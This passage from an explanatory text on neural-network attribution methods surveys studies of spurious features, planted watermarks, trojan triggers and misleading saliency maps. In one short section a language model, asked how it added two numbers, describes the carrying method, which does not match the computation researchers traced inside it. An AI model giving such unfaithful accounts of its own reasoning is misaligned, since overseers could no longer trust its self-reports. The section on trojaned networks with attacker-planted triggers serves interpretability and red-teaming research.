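A bank employee can still use Shapley values to find out why one forecast is higher than average. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies only when the employee uses them to predict what would happen if the client's income changed.

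Knowledge about the model can make even that prediction possible. If the model is linear, dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives the slope. If developers have built a model whose output moves in only one direction as income rises, then a positive integrated gradients score, measured from a baseline with a lower income, means that the output rises with income. Such a model could not compute the function $g$, which rises and then falls. The theorem also doesn't cover the gradient, LIME or Grad-CAM, but that doesn't guarantee that they work.

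So a score of zero for the hospital's tag from SHAP or integrated gradients doesn't prove that an unrestricted network ignores the tag, and a large score doesn't prove that small changes to the tag would alter the diagnosis. To find out, the hospital has to change the tag and run the network again.

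## Faithful attributions of models that rely on unexpected features

If changing the hospital tag on an X-ray changes a model's diagnosis, then a saliency map that highlights the tag is right, even if it looks absurd. The tag is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to it. Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier, which relied on the word "Posting", is probably another example. Some models behave even more strangely, and a method that produced only sensible-looking attributions would hide this.

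### Questions cut down to one word

People who use attributions usually look at the highest-scoring words. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) instead removed the lowest-scoring ones. They used a form of occlusion, scoring each word by how much the model's confidence in its answer falls without it. Their method, input reduction, removes the lowest-scoring word, scores the rest again, and repeats this for as long as the answer stays the same. In practice, they estimated the scores from the gradient and considered several low-scoring words for removal at each step, to find the shortest possible remaining input.

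One of their models answered questions about a paragraph of text. According to the paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV had given Nikola Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and Tesla had spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cut the question down to "did". The model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose to 0.91.

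The same thing happened in two other tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and answering questions about pictures. The average remnant was between 1.5 and 2.3 words. Feng and colleagues then gave crowd workers 200 examples per task that the models had answered correctly. The last column comes from an attempted remedy, described below.

| Task | Human score, full input | Reduced input | Reduced input after the remedy |
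|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 81 | 32 | 52 |
| Sentence pairs: one follows from the other | 76 | 28 | 32 |
| Sentence pairs: neutral | 55 | 53 | 51 |
| Sentence pairs: contradiction | 76 | 61 | 64 |
| Questions about a picture | 76 | 41 | 52 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the remnants don't contain enough information to support any answer. This conclusion fits the questions about paragraphs better than the sentence pairs, where people still recognized 61% of the contradictions.

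The word "did" doesn't explain the model's original answer. The model had never trained on one-word questions, so it hadn't learned to be unsure about them, and Feng and colleagues attribute the result to this overconfidence. The model also still had the paragraph, and could perhaps pick out a likely answer with little help from the question. *Adapt or Get Left Behind*, a 2019 paper that used input reduction to look for the causes of errors in sentiment classifiers, also warns that the method needs meaningful confidence values on unfamiliar inputs.

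Another example gives better evidence about the full question. A paragraph named the practice grounds of two football teams, and the question was where the Broncos practiced for the Super Bowl. The first word removed was "Broncos". Without it, nobody can tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. A low attribution score for "Broncos" would correctly show that the model barely relies on the word, even though it would look like a failure of the attribution method.

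As a remedy, Feng and colleagues trained the models further, rewarding them for correct answers on normal inputs and for uncertainty on the remnants $\tilde{x}$:

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $f(y \mid x)$ is the model's confidence in the correct answer $y$, $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its confidence evenly over all answers, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", and people did better on most of the new remnants. Training on randomly shortened inputs didn't have this effect. But the remedy trains the model to be less confident about fragments, and it's unclear how much this changes how the model processes a complete question.

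### Images with 95% of their pixels missing

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, did something similar with images. They looked for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels $S$ for which

$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau,$$

where $f_c$ is the network's confidence in class $c$, $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.99, and $x_S$ is the image with every pixel outside $S$ replaced by the average value over all images. This is a weaker notion of sufficiency than the logical one behind the repaired Shapley values, which requires the prediction to hold whatever the other pixels are.

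The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and kept only the 5% of pixels in each picture that best preserved the network's confidence, about 50 scattered pixels. One network classified 92.5% of the test pictures correctly whether it saw the full picture or only the selected pixels, and it was slightly more confident with only the selected pixels. With a random 5% of the pixels, it did no better than guessing. Four people who tried to classify a sample of the pictures from the selected pixels alone got 19% right, where guessing would give 10%.

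On the larger photographs of ImageNet, a network needed on average only 9% of the pixels to be at least 90% confident. These pixels often lay near the border, away from the object. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

To test whether the network was just behaving oddly on images with missing pixels, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected pixels. These also reached about 92.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they reached 71% with 10% of the pixels, compared with 77% for full images. Carter and colleagues take this as proof that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns that carry over to new images.

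But the way the pixels were chosen may have raised the new networks' accuracy. The first network sees the whole picture, and the procedure keeps the pixels that support its answer, so the choice of pixels may itself reveal that answer. Carter and colleagues kept the true label out of the selection, but the first network's answer is right 92.5% of the time. Training on a random 5% of the pixels avoids this problem, and those networks still reached about 50% accuracy. So a few scattered pixels do carry a good deal of information about the class, though perhaps less than the new networks' accuracy suggests.

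A sufficient subset of pixels also may not be what the network used on the full image. Two search procedures found different subsets for the same networks, and the way the search broke ties produced one cluster of pixels along the bottom border. When a second network with the same architecture and training data classified the subsets found for the first network, its accuracy fell from about 95% to 26%.

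Carter and colleagues found two partial remedies, which they judged by whether the network needed more pixels to be confident. One is to average several networks. The other is to delete a random fifth of the pixels during both training and use. For one architecture, this lowered accuracy on normal pictures from 95% to 94% but raised it on blurred or otherwise corrupted ones from 75% to 80%. They also conclude that if a network relies on nonsensical patterns, a faithful attribution method has to show them, and a method designed to produce sensible-looking maps would reassure people who ought to be worried.

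### The source tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image classifier, with a deep neural network on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. The two were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precision scores of 80.5 and 81.6. But when layer-wise relevance propagation was used to map what each model relied on, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner of the picture.

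About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag in the corner, and apparently nobody had noticed in the years that researchers had used the collection. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the pictures came from Flickr, where horse photographs often carried a copyright watermark.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The older model no longer recognized the horse, but the neural network's prediction stayed the same. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older model classified it as a horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the map, because some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation depend little on a network's later layers.

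The neural network had a shortcut of its own, which the team missed when they looked through its maps by hand. They found it by computing maps for a whole class, shrinking them to a common size, linking each to its most similar neighbours and looking for clusters. One cluster of aeroplane maps highlighted the borders, where the software had padded the pictures to make them square. Aeroplane photographs tend to have plain blue sky at the edges, so the padding was plain blue too. Changing the padding had a strong effect on the network's output. A single map can expose reliance on a tag that no horse expert would accept, but highlighted sky at the edge of an aeroplane picture looks suspicious only when it recurs across many maps.

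### Letters on COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* and found that they lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

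To find out why, they used expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines. The baselines were X-rays of patients without COVID-19, so the scores reflected how an image differed from those X-rays, which is close to what a radiologist looks for. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image corners, the diaphragm and the laterality markers (letters that show which side of the patient is which). The style of these markers differed between the sources.

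DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, multiplying the latter's odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the output for the positive image as much, and only four raised it as much for the negative one. This rules out that any pasted patch would have had the same effect, although the figures are for a single pair of images.

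Testing at another hospital catches only some shortcuts. If men are more likely than women to test positive at both hospitals, a network that recognizes a patient's sex from the X-ray will do fairly well at both. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can still recognize sex at new hospitals, as well as the direction from which the X-ray was taken. They conclude that real signs of disease account for only a minority of their models' performance. That's plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining performance came from such shortcuts.

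The choice of architecture made little difference, but Janizek told Physics World that collecting better data had "a very sizable impact". In a later comparison, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, saliency maps again highlighted both plausible regions of the chest and things like heart monitor wires and annotations. The paper describes the wires and annotations only as possible shortcuts, and the maps alone don't support a stronger claim.

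### Asthma as a sign of low risk

A model can be dangerous to use even when its predictions are accurate and the attribution correctly shows what it relies on. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models that predict a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals can admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. In the 1990s, a program that learned readable rules from patient records produced the rule that asthma lowers this risk.

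Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The team had a more accurate neural network but decided against using it because it might have learned the same rule, or similar ones that nobody had noticed.

Suppose that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, and that those with asthma have a 20% risk of dying with ordinary care and a 5% risk with intensive care. If the existing policy is to give asthma patients intensive care, the records reflect only the 5% risk. A model trained on these records correctly predicts that risk under the existing policy, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would send home asthma patients, whose risk without intensive care is 20% or more.

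Caruana and colleagues' own model adds up a separate function for each feature, plus some for pairs of features:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted risk. Each function can be graphed, so an expert can see the asthma effect without a separate attribution method and correct it by hand.

### Surprises that turned out to be sound

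Expert knowledge can also be incomplete. Pathologists had long graded breast cancers by the appearance of the cancer cells. *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival* (Beck et al., 2011) used a program to measure 6,642 features of the cancer cells and the stroma, the connective tissue around them, in microscope images. The score from a model built on these features was strongly associated with survival among 248 patients in the Netherlands and 328 in Vancouver. In the model, three features of the stroma were more strongly associated with survival than the features of the cancer cells were.

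A pathologist who saw a heatmap of this model might have dismissed it for highlighting the wrong tissue. The evidence for the model came from two groups of patients, and the second makes it less likely that the model relied on a quirk of one hospital's slides. This evidence doesn't rule out a shortcut that works in both groups, or show that changing the stroma would help anyone survive.

More recently, Lindsey and colleagues traced how a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They scored the contributions of components inside the network because attributing the answer to the input could only have shown that the digits matter. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, while another determined that it had to end in 5. This method is unusual but reasonable. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described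 the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Most readers would expect that explanation, which makes it more plausible than the internal scores, but it doesn't match the computation the researchers found.

### What a surprise is worth

A radiologist knows enough about lungs and diseases to say that a hospital tag doesn't cause pneumonia, but she can't tell from that knowledge whether a particular network uses the tag. How strongly she should suspect that it does, after seeing the attribution map, depends on the attribution method.

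Suppose that one network in ten relies on the tag, and that the method highlights the tag in 90% of those networks. If it also highlights the tag in 30% of the others, because the tag has sharp edges, then the probability that this network relies on it is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3} = 0.25.$$

If the method highlights the tag in only 3% of the other networks, the probability is 0.77. The radiologist is equally surprised in both cases. Her surprise is a good reason to investigate, but it would be premature to reject the network in the first case or the attribution method in the second.

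### Changing the suspected feature

The next step is to change the feature and measure the output, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse tag. This works best if the feature is both removed and added. Suppose a network reports pneumonia if an X-ray contains either the hospital's tag or a shadow on the lung. If an X-ray has both, removing just one changes nothing, because the other is enough. A hospital that only removed the tag from such X-rays would wrongly conclude that the network ignores it. Pasting the tag onto the X-rays of healthy patients would reveal the mistake, because the network would then report pneumonia. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) tests attribution methods by planting spurious features in the data. It uses the same kind of either-or function to criticize tests that delete the highest-scoring features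 one after another.

The same problem arises inside networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes cases in which researchers disable one component and the behaviour stays the same because another takes over. An unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that a component played no part. The paper also mentions work on language models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. Studies from 2026 found that these "latent thoughts" often don't cause the models' answers at all, although researchers had proposed explanations of how the thoughts shape the answers.

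Editing can also mislead in the other direction, because the edited image is an unfamiliar input. Editing random patches of the same size, as in the COVID-19 study, is a sensible control, but it doesn't reproduce every side effect that matters.

Retraining without the suspected feature avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it tests a different model. Even if the new model is just as accurate, the original may have relied on the feature, because the new one could have learned to use a substitute.

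Even a clean result establishes only that the model uses the feature. Deleting asthma from a patient's record would raise the predicted risk, as the attribution implies, but the experiment would not show that asthma patients had received better care. Someone would need to know how the hospital treats them to discover that.

Someone also has to suspect a feature before testing for it. Developers can test directly for watermarks and padding artifacts they already know about, with little need for saliency maps. But they don't know every such feature in advance, so the maps are useful for suggesting what to test, provided that the attribution method doesn't miss the feature.

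## Experiments in which the right attribution is known

Researchers don't have a list of the features that an ordinary network uses, so they can't check directly whether an attribution method has missed one. In a known-answer test, they get around this by modifying the data or the network so that they know in advance which features the network must use or can't use.

### Why a box around the object doesn't settle it

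An easier check is to draw a box around the object in each photograph and measure how much of the saliency map falls inside it. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, object that this assumes the network uses only what is inside the box, although networks also rely on the surroundings. The check would reject a faithful map of the classifier that recognized horses by a source tag in the corner, and it could accept the output of an edge detector.

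Zhou and colleagues raise the same objection to studies that compare attributions with scientific knowledge, or with the words people marked as reasons for a label. A text classifier may be accurate because it uses grammatical quirks that no annotator would mark. They also question why SmoothGrad is considered an improvement on the gradient. SmoothGrad's maps are less noisy and easier to read, but nobody has shown that a correct map should be smooth.

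### Forcing a network to use a planted feature

If researchers only add a watermark to every X-ray that shows cancer, the network could still rely on the tumours instead of the watermark, so the right attribution isn't known. Zhou and colleagues therefore first weaken the original link between image and label by keeping each label with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. With two classes, a network that uses only the original content of the images then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. For $r = 0.5$, the labels are random and the limit is 50%.

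Next, they add the watermark to the images whose new label is "cancer". A network that clearly exceeds the limit must be using the watermark. A network that guesses on 200 test images has a probability of about $10^{-44}$ of getting at least 95% of them right, so luck is not a realistic explanation.

An attribution passes if nearly all its credit lies in the region $R$ where the watermark appears:

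$$\text{share}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\phi_i|} \approx 1$$

This also applies to images without the watermark, because the network can recognize them by its absence. If different classes have watermarks in different places, $R$ includes all these places.

### Saliency maps for relabeled birds

For the image experiments, Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of bird species that a network often confuses, such as two kinds of tern. They altered part of each photograph from one class by adding a watermark, blur or pixel noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. They trained 100 networks with $r = 0.5$, and 70% of these classified more than 95% of the test pictures correctly. They computed maps for these networks with the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP.

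None of the methods consistently gave the planted region close to 100% of the attribution. SHAP did best, giving an average of 69% to regions that covered 40% of the picture, where random scores would have given about 40%. The methods often did better when the clue was the presence of a watermark than when it was the absence of one. Hesse and colleagues' non-target attribution (2026) is meant to address this problem.

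Three further checks gave similar results:

- As a network's accuracy rises during training, it must rely more on the planted feature, so the share should rise too. It did so consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. For other combinations, the trend was weak or noisy.
- The size of a watermark's lettering shouldn't matter as long as the network uses it. SHAP gave more credit to larger lettering, which is unfortunate because people most need help with features they can barely see. The other methods showed no consistent trend.
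- With $r$ above 0.5, the network can use the birds as well. Zhou and colleagues treated accuracy as a payoff to be divided between the planted feature and the rest of the picture. Accuracy is 0.5 with neither, 1 with the planted feature, and at most $r$ with the rest alone, so the Shapley share of the planted feature is at least $1.5 - r$. For $r = 0.8$, that's 70%. Many maps fell outside the allowed range, including some SHAP maps.

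A share of nearly 1 is a strict standard. A map that gives 40% of the credit to a watermark covering 5% of the picture fails it, though a reader would probably still notice the watermark.

Some credit outside the planted region may be correct. Some photographs are bright all over, so a network can detect a brightened patch more reliably by comparing it with the rest of the photograph. The surroundings then act as a suppressor variable, which the network does use. This could explain some of the seemingly misplaced credit for brightness, hue and blur. It is less likely to explain the credit for watermarks, whose lettering is recognizable without a comparison.

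### Articles in beer reviews

The same procedure works for text. Many language networks contain an attention mechanism, which gives every word a weight and bases the answer on a weighted average of the words' internal representations. People often read these weights as attributions. Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to 12,000 beer reviews. They then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so that only the articles revealed the label.

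In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label. In the other half, they changed all the articles to a single one picked at random. They trained 11 networks on each version, all of which were more than 97% accurate:

| Articles that reveal the label | Attention on these articles | Their share of all words | Attention on the other articles | Their share of all words |
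|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 10.3% | 7.9% | – | – |
| First half only | 15.9% | 4.1% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Second half only | 12.0% | 3.8% | 12.6% | 4.1% |

On average, at least three quarters of the attention went to words that had nothing to do with the label. The results also varied a lot between training runs. One network trained on the "first half" reviews focused only on the correct articles, but the networks from the other runs did not.

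A likely reason is that these networks process the whole review in both directions before they compute the weights, so information about an article can reach the representations of other words. A large weight shows which position the network used, but the information at that position may have come from elsewhere in the review.

Rationale models did much better. In these models, one part selects some of the review's words and another classifies the review from those words alone. When all the articles revealed the label, the two models that Zhou and colleagues tested selected articles almost perfectly, except for one model at its lowest selection rate. In the harder version, both still selected almost only articles, but they sometimes picked useless ones and missed useful ones, especially the model trained by reinforcement learning. The design guarantees that the classifier receives only the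 selected words, but not that each of those words affects the answer.

### Gradients that highlight an empty block

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) made pictures from two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label. The other contained the same pattern of lines in every picture, so it had no information about the label. Their networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the uninformative block changed almost no predictions. The gradient nevertheless highlighted both blocks.

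When the digit was always in the top block, the gradient highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues conclude that the gradient for one picture also highlights places where other pictures have their digit.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let the input be ten numbers, nine of them 0. The remaining number is 1 or −1, appears somewhere in the first five positions, and has the label as its sign. The function

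$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

classifies every such input correctly. Its gradient is 1 in each of the first five positions and 0 in the rest, wherever the signal happens to be. Shah and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen in an extremely wide network with one hidden layer. They showed that one of the classifiers with the largest possible margin, which is the kind that training tends towards, has an equally large gradient in every block where the signal could appear.

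This gradient correctly shows that putting a 1 in an empty position would change the output. But that only tells a reader where evidence can appear in general, not where it is in this picture. Gradient times input would find the right position in the example, because all the others contain zeros. It doesn't have this advantage in the two-block pictures, because the uninformative block contains lines.

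SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion also highlighted the uninformative block. The occlusion result suggests that the lines had some effect on the class score, though rarely enough to change the predicted class.

Credit leaked much less in networks that had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to give the right answer even after someone has made the most harmful small change to the input. In the example, suppose an adversary can shift every number by 0.35. Five such shifts change the sum by 1.75, which is enough to flip the answer. A network can resist this by ignoring numbers between −0.4 and 0.4:

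$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 0.4) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i - 0.4)\big]$$

The gradient in the empty positions is then zero. The trained networks behaved similarly, but Shah and colleagues could only conjecture that adversarial training leads to this kind of solution.

They also ran an indirect test on ordinary photographs, training new networks on only the highest-scoring or only the lowest-scoring pixels of each picture. For standard networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the lowest-scoring pixels led to better accuracy than the highest-scoring ones when less than about 40% of the pixels were kept. This is weaker evidence than the two-block pictures because the new networks may have learned different features from the original ones.

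### Pictures that cannot have affected the output

Rao and colleagues modified the network as well as the data. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid and measured how much of the positive credit for a class fell on the photograph of that class. In an ordinary network, credit on another photograph might still be faithful, because if the grid contains two breeds of dog, the second dog may really raise the score for the first breed. So they sent each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own classifier. No pixel in one photograph could then influence the classifier for another.

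They put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners. Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only the top left one could have affected the output. This happened because Grad-CAM averages the gradient across positions, which loses the information about where it came from. Suppose a feature map has the value 4 in both corners, and the gradient is 1 in the top left and 0 in the bottom right. Averaged over just these two corners, the gradient is ½. Grad-CAM multiplies the feature map by this average, so each corner gets a score of 2. LayerCAM, a variant that skips the averaging, did not have this problem.

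The gradient, integrated gradients, gradient times input and guided backpropagation were nearly perfect. This is weak evidence in their favor, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. Guided backpropagation passes for this reason, even though it fails the randomization tests. Occlusion also did well, but RISE, which covers the picture with random masks, gave noisy results because a pixel in the wrong photograph can share a mask with an important pixel and get some of its credit. As Rao and colleagues acknowledge, their test detects only credit given to pixels that could not have affected the output. It does not show which pixels in the right photograph mattered.

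With ordinary connected networks, the gradient methods spread positive credit almost evenly over right and wrong photographs, while Grad-CAM concentrated it on the right one. But Grad-CAM has an easier task, because it explains only what happens after the last convolutional layer. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients and gradient times input to the same layer, the difference mostly disappeared. Blurring the integrated gradients maps also helped a great deal. So a difference between two methods may depend more on where in the network they start than on how they divide credit.

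### Planted triggers and a blank map

A trojaned network gives an answer chosen by an attacker whenever a trigger, such as a small patch, appears in the picture. An attribution for that answer should highlight the trigger. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) compares 16 methods from a standard software library with an edge detector on 100 pictures with planted triggers. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. The gradient, LIME, an estimate of Shapley values and two other methods were only slightly better than the edge detector on average.

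The test measured the average difference between each map and an ideal map, which was 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. By this measure, every method except occlusion did worse than a blank map on almost all the pictures.

This result depends heavily on how the measure treats faint scores. Suppose the trigger covers 100 of 10,000 pixels. A blank map is wrong by 1 on each of these pixels, for an average error of 0.01. A map with 1 on the trigger and 0.02 everywhere else has an average error of about 0.02, twice as large, although the trigger is fifty times brighter than its surroundings and easy to see. A map that highlighted a single trigger pixel and nothing else would also beat the blank map. The result therefore shows that most maps put a lot of credit in the wrong places or failed to put much on the trigger, but not that a person looking at them would overlook the trigger.

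Occlusion may not work as well on other flaws. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* notes that it struggles with very small features, very large ones, and groups of features that work together.

### Hospital tags, background blur and false alarms

In all these tests, the researchers knew what the map should highlight. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) also looked at what happens when the person reading the map doesn't know. They used hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays (to grade arthritis) and photographs of dogs. In the training data, they gave one class a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

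To check whether a network relied on the planted feature, which high accuracy alone would not show, they added the feature to pictures from other classes. They called the network spurious if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the class with the feature, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and every planted feature.

They then compared saliency maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), in three ways:

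- The known-signal measure compares the spurious network's map for a tagged picture with an ideal map that highlights only the tag.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps of the spurious and normal networks for pictures without the tag. If these maps are alike, someone who sees only such pictures has no reason to suspect the spurious network.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps for tagged pictures. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map. High values mean that the method makes a sound network look as if it relied on the tag.

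The results for bone age were:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: spurious network and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: normal network and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag: both networks, tagged pictures | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: both networks, untagged pictures | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
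| Blur: spurious network and ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat similarity values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The maps highlighted the tag in networks that relied on it. Similarity was lower for knees, at around 0.5 for every method except guided backpropagation.

The false alarms are more worrying. For dogs, the gradient map of a normal network had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map for the tag, compared with 0.71 for a network that relied on the tag. In this case, a highlighted tag would not be evidence that the network used it.

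The maps were much worse at revealing a blurred background. Part of the difference may come from the similarity measure, because SSIM counts two empty areas as identical. The ideal map for a tag is empty almost everywhere, so it is easy to match, while the ideal map for blur covers the whole background. The paper's appendix also gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison for blur on bone age, with no explanation of the discrepancy. But Zhou and colleagues' results also suggest that changes like blur are hard to find, which makes the overall conclusion more believable than any single number.

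The cause-for-concern measure is hard to interpret too. Most methods produced rather different maps for the two networks even on untagged pictures. But two normal networks might also produce different maps, and a hospital with only one network has nothing to compare it with. A difference between two maps also doesn't show that a hospital tag caused it.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

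Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to judge dog classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some received a warning about possible spurious features. The explanations came from SmoothGrad, from TCAV (which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that someone has defined in advance) or from a method that shows the most influential training examples. A control group saw only the predictions. The median ratings were:

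| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the spurious network, and only when warned. SmoothGrad helped somewhat, as unwarned participants who saw its maps rated the spurious network 3, compared with 4 in the control group, a statistically significant difference. But 3 is the middle of the scale, which is too unclear for a hospital to rely on.

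### When attributions find the flaw

In a 2020 study with more favourable results, Adebayo and others trained a network to tell dogs from birds in photographs whose backgrounds always matched the label. They found that attributions could identify this kind of spurious feature. Zhou and colleagues dispute that the right attribution was known, because they found that a network could also be highly accurate on the same dataset using the animals alone. Highlighting the background was therefore not necessarily correct. The 2022 study avoided this problem by adding the planted feature and checking that the predictions changed.

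*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disagrees with the pessimistic conclusion about unknown features, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting them. The horse photographs support this, since nobody seems to have suspected the source tag beforehand. People can therefore detect a feature without first suspecting it, though the tag was easier to detect because it was small, visible and common.

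A saliency map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, so the chance of finding the tag this way depends on how common it is. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, so the chance that 20 randomly chosen ones would all lack it is about 1%. If the tag appeared in one photograph in 50, that chance would be 67%. Someone who already suspects the tag can pick pictures that contain it, as Adebayo and colleagues recommend. They add that the map should explain the output for the class that the suspected feature predicts.

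A blur, a change in brightness or a difference between scanners is harder to find this way, because it may affect most of the picture. Even a map that correctly highlights the whole background doesn't show whether the network relies on the blur, the scenery or the lighting. An analyst would have to suspect the blur and then sharpen the background to see whether the prediction changes.

The right method also depends on the network and the kind of flaw, as occlusion's mixed record shows. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that, before examining the real network, developers train similar ones that are certain to use a known feature and check that the chosen method finds it. A hospital worried about tags could train one network that must rely on a tag and another that never saw one, then compute maps for the same tagged X-rays. If the maps highlight the tag for both networks, the hospital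 should choose a different method before examining the network it wants to use.

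## How readers come to trust a misleading attribution

A hospital can choose its attribution method carefully and still go wrong, because someone has to interpret the attribution map. Researchers have measured how explanations affect people's confidence, the accuracy of their decisions, and how often they notice the model's errors. An explanation can make people more confident without improving their decisions. It can also improve decisions on average while making the model's errors harder to notice.

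### From a highlighted nodule to a false sense of security

Suppose a radiologist looks at a saliency map from a network that detects lung cancer, and the highlight covers a nodule. The map shows only where the attribution scores are high, but she recognizes the nodule and assumes that the network recognized it too. She then feels less need to check the rest of the scan or ask how the network does on unusual patients. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence because it fits what one already believes.

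In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) trained a network to distinguish benign from malignant tumours in CT scans. The network was 86% accurate, and its attention maps highlighted the lung nodules. They suspect the maps would satisfy clinicians at first glance, but the maps don't show which parts of a tumour the network used, or whether those parts counted for or against cancer. They warn that an explanation that covers only a small fraction of a model's behaviour can make people overconfident in both the model and the explanation method. They describe a separate problem, anthropomorphism, in which people tend to assume that a network reasons more like a human than it does.

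*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows that a map can look sensible but explain little about the network's answer. One map shows the evidence that a photograph contains a Siberian husky, and it highlights the dog. A second map shows the evidence that the same photograph contains a transverse flute, and it looks essentially the same. Someone who saw only the first map would probably conclude that the network had a good reason for its answer.

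Rudin objects to the habit of publishing maps only for the correct class, because the maps for all classes could be identical even if the model were always wrong. The husky is a single example, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but anyone can repeat the check by drawing a second map for an absurd class. If the two maps are similar, the highlighted pixels give no reason to prefer "husky" to "flute". Similar maps don't prove that the method is unfaithful, though, because a network may use the same pixels as evidence for one class and against another, and many heatmaps don't show which.

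### What people conclude from saliency maps

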